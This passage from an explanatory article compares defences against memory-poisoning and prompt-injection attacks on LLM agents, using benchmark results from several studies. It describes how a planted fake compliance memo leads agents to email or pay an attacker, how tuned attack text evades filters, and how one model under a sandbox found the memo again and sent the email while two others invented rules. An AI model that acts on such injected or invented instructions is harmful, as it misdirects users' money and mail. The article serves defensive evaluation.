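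The study tested nine open models under seven conditions (six defences and no defence). It ran each model 40 times per condition with the fake memo and 40 times without it, for a total of 5,040 runs. "RAG" in the table stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches documents and adds the results to the model's context.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
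| None | | 88.6% |
| Minimizer | Removes irrelevant text from the user's request | 88.9% |
| Sanitizer | Looks for injections in the user's request | 88.9% |
| RAG Sanitizer | Looks for injections in retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| RAG LLM Judge | Asks a small model whether each document is malicious | 88.9% |
| Prompt Hardening | Adds security rules to the agent's instructions | 77.8% |
| Memory Sandbox | Stops the agent from reading the contents of stored entries | 11.1% |

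Minimizer and Sanitizer failed because they checked only the user's request, and the hostile text was in the memo. The two RAG defences checked the memo but never removed it in 360 attempts each. Both were weak versions: the RAG sanitizer had learned from only 60 examples, and the RAG judge had only 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger judge might do better. Under Prompt Hardening, most models acknowledged the security rules but gave priority to the fake compliance rule.

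Memory Sandbox stopped the attack on all eight models that were vulnerable without a defence, but the attack success rate on the ninth, QwQ-32B, rose from 0% to 100%. Without a defence, QwQ-32B drafted the email but declined to send it. When Memory Sandbox kept it from reading the saved rule, it found the memo again among the company's documents and sent the email. The attack therefore succeeded through prompt injection from a document that was still available, not through memory poisoning.

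Leong reports that Memory Sandbox did not make the agents less useful, because they completed every harmless task. But they could evidently complete those tasks without reading any stored values, so the result is weak evidence about work that depends on memory. An assistant that can see the title "Halden payment terms" but not the terms has lost most of the benefit of remembering them. During attacks, two models invented a company rule to replace the values they couldn't see, and the addresses they made up happened to be harmless.

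The 5,040 runs also cover only nine models. The models ran at temperature zero, and the main percentages correspond to whole numbers of models (88.9% is eight of nine, 77.8% is seven and 11.1% is one). Each row therefore provides closer to nine observations than 360 for predicting how another model would behave. Leong also chose models that had proved vulnerable in an earlier screening, so the 88.6% is not an estimate for models in general. In 100 screening runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved the memo and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a warning about it instead.

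Every attacked agent in the main test stored something, since the user had asked it to save the rules, and no defence acted at the write stage. One model usually split the memo into two entries, one for the rule and one for the outside address, so deleting only the rule would have left the attacker's address in memory.

### What security costs in useful work

Piet and colleagues measured more carefully how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. They gave an email assistant seven kinds of harmless tasks, most of which need memory, and tuned the Trojan Hippo attack separately for each defence. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory system that searches past conversations. The attack had to still work after 100 harmless sessions.

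| Defence | Attack success | Average success on harmless work | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from those sessions |
| Limit stored chunks to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Some accuracy on several kinds of work |
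| Block sending after contact with untrusted content | 0% | 71% | Replying to emails the agent has read |
| No memory | 5% | 18% | Almost everything that needs a past session |

The agent averaged only 18% without memory, so even the strictest defence keeps much of memory's benefit. Each attack rate comes from 20 test cases, so the difference between 0% and 5% is a single case.

The rule that blocks sending reached 0% with every model and memory system tested. It works as follows:

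1. Each session starts as untainted.
2. Reading the inbox or retrieving a tainted memory makes the session tainted, and it stays that way.
3. Every new memory takes the session's current label.
4. The scaffold refuses to send email from a tainted session.

The agent stores the hostile text after reading the inbox, so the stored memory is labelled tainted. If the agent retrieves that memory in a later session, the new session becomes tainted too, and the scaffold blocks any email, whatever the model decides. This proof depends on correct labels, so a summary that combines tainted and clean notes must also be labelled tainted. The proof covers only sending email, and a false memory could still change the agent's advice.

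This rule would severely restrict the invoice agent, which reads the mailbox before every payment. If the rule also covered payments, a person would have to approve each one. The rule would not restrict an agent that only answers questions about past emails. Piet and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each kind of work by how often a company needs it. They also report a harmonic mean, which is zero under this rule because one kind of work fails completely.

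The 71% average for this rule may be too high. Piet and colleagues expected the rule to block work that involves reading an email and sending a reply based on an older memory, yet this kind of work scored 100%. Counting it as blocked would lower the average to 56%.

The results for the 80-character limit show why the attacks needed tuning. With a memory that the agent writes explicitly, the attack success rate for Gemini was 85% with or without the limit, because the tuned text was short enough to fit. A fixed set of longer attacks would have made the limit look much more effective.

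### What counts as the attacker's budget

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the effort behind it. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *a* emails works is

1 − 0.99^a

If a defence stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts on one agent are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the defence may still fail against a persistent attacker.

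The attacker's budget also includes preparation, because an attacker can try many versions of a message on a copy of the agent and send the target only the best one. Researchers should report the number of trials and the number of delivered messages separately, along with the attacker's model, access and feedback.

AgentLAB, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, has 644 cases in 28 environments. A planner proposes strategies to the attacking model, which writes the hostile text and revises it after a judge assesses it. For some attacks, a verifier also tests tool calls in the environment. Memory-poisoning attacks get at most 12 turns. The table gives the success rates of these attacks against two defences from single-turn research, one that repeats the user's request at every round and one that scans tool results with DeBERTa, a small classifier.

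| Model | No defence | Repeated request | DeBERTa detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 48.0% | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 34.6% | 24.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 43.2% | 55.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.8% | 8.1% | 32.7% |

The detector reduced the average success rate of memory poisoning from 51% to 38%. It reduced that of task injection, which uses several injected messages to add the attacker's task to the user's, from 54% to 12%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every task injection but failed in more than a third of the memory-poisoning cases. Newer versions of these models exist, but the results are good evidence that a defence's success against prompt injection does not carry over to memory poisoning.

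AgentLAB also reports turns to success, the average number of turns that successful attacks took. This measure can mislead because it leaves out failures. An attack that works once on the first turn and fails 99 times averages one turn. A curve of success rate against the turn limit is more informative. Against Qwen-3, task injection's success rate levelled off at about 90% after three turns, so a larger limit would have added little.

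The attacker's effort can also change which memory system looks safest. Yang and colleagues had a model tune the hostile text for each memory system in MemoryDojo, using separate practice tasks. The table compares the tuned and untuned text on first-session success and on later-task reach, which is the share of later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

| Memory system | Later-task reach, untuned | Tuned | First-session success, untuned | Tuned |
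|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.02% | 44.01% | 25.27% | 19.35% |
| Graphiti | 7.76% | 9.31% | 23.12% | 4.30% |
| Letta | 15.30% | 46.26% | 24.19% | 25.81% |
| Mem0 | 7.90% | 21.02% | 20.97% | 9.68% |
| Memora | 20.38% | 29.76% | 23.12% | 24.73% |

Tuning the attack text moved Letta from third-highest later-task reach to the highest. Letta retrieved the tuned text only slightly more often, but agents that retrieved it carried out the attacker's goal 64% of the time, up from 24%. Graphiti's reach changed little because it still returned the text in fewer than a third of later sessions. Mem0 looked almost as safe as Graphiti against untuned text, but its later-task reach was more than twice as high after tuning.

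Tuning also made the attack less visible at first. A tester who checked only the session in which the agent was exposed to the attack would have concluded that the tuned text was much weaker against Graphiti and Mem0, although it later did more harm than the untuned text with both.

### A fair test of a defence

A test of a new defence for the invoice agent should meet these conditions:

- **Attacker:** The report states what the attacker knows, how many trials it runs beforehand and how many emails it delivers.
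- **Adaptation:** The attacker tunes its text against the defence itself, with the same allowance for every defence.
- **Harmless work:** Some tasks need memory, and some contain true statements that resemble the attack. In one of them, Halden really does change banks.
- **Agent budget:** The defended and undefended agents have the same total budget. If a filter runs a large model on every email, the undefended agent could use those tokens to check the supplier table.
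- **No memory:** The same agent also does the tasks without memory. A defence that does no better than this on harmless work offers little reason to keep the memory.
- **Separate stores:** Each case starts with its own copy of the memory, so that one attack cannot affect another.

The no-memory run can reveal false positives, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the hostile text as the clean-memory control described earlier does. When *SAFE-Mem* (2026) ran MPBench's attack cases with an empty memory, two models gave the attacker's answer in 0.0% and 0.2% of them, so nearly all the successes in its main test depended on memory.

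That test also shows why each case needs its own memory store. With no defence, GPT-5.6-Terra stored the hostile content in 21.9% of cases but gave the attacker's answer in 26.7%. *SAFE-Mem* explains that the cases shared a memory, so an answer could draw on similar content from another case. Sharing memory could make a write defence look less effective than it is, because poison from one case can affect answers in many others.

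### Tuned attacks and everyday risk

Tuned attacks may overstate the risk that most companies face. Piet and colleagues describe their well-informed attacker as an upper bound, and few attackers who email a company will first build a copy of its agent. The text they tuned for GPT-5-mini with Mem0 succeeded 85% of the time on that setup, but never when used unchanged on GPT-5. Even in MemoryDojo, later-task reach was at most 5.32% when the memory already held about 50 conversations. The companies that Microsoft caught promoting themselves through prefilled links used free, ready-made tools.

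This objection is right about how often attacks succeed today. A company's expected losses depend on how many people try, which none of these benchmarks measures. But the objection is a weaker reason to test defences only against fixed text, because an attacker can tune a message once and send it to every company that uses the same product. Some tuned text also transfers to other models. The same GPT-5-mini attacks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 with conversation search.

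Researchers can report both rates. The untuned rate, combined with an estimate of how many hostile messages arrive, is better for estimating everyday losses. The tuned rate matters more for an agent that can move money, because a single successful attack may be expensive and the attacker can choose when to try.
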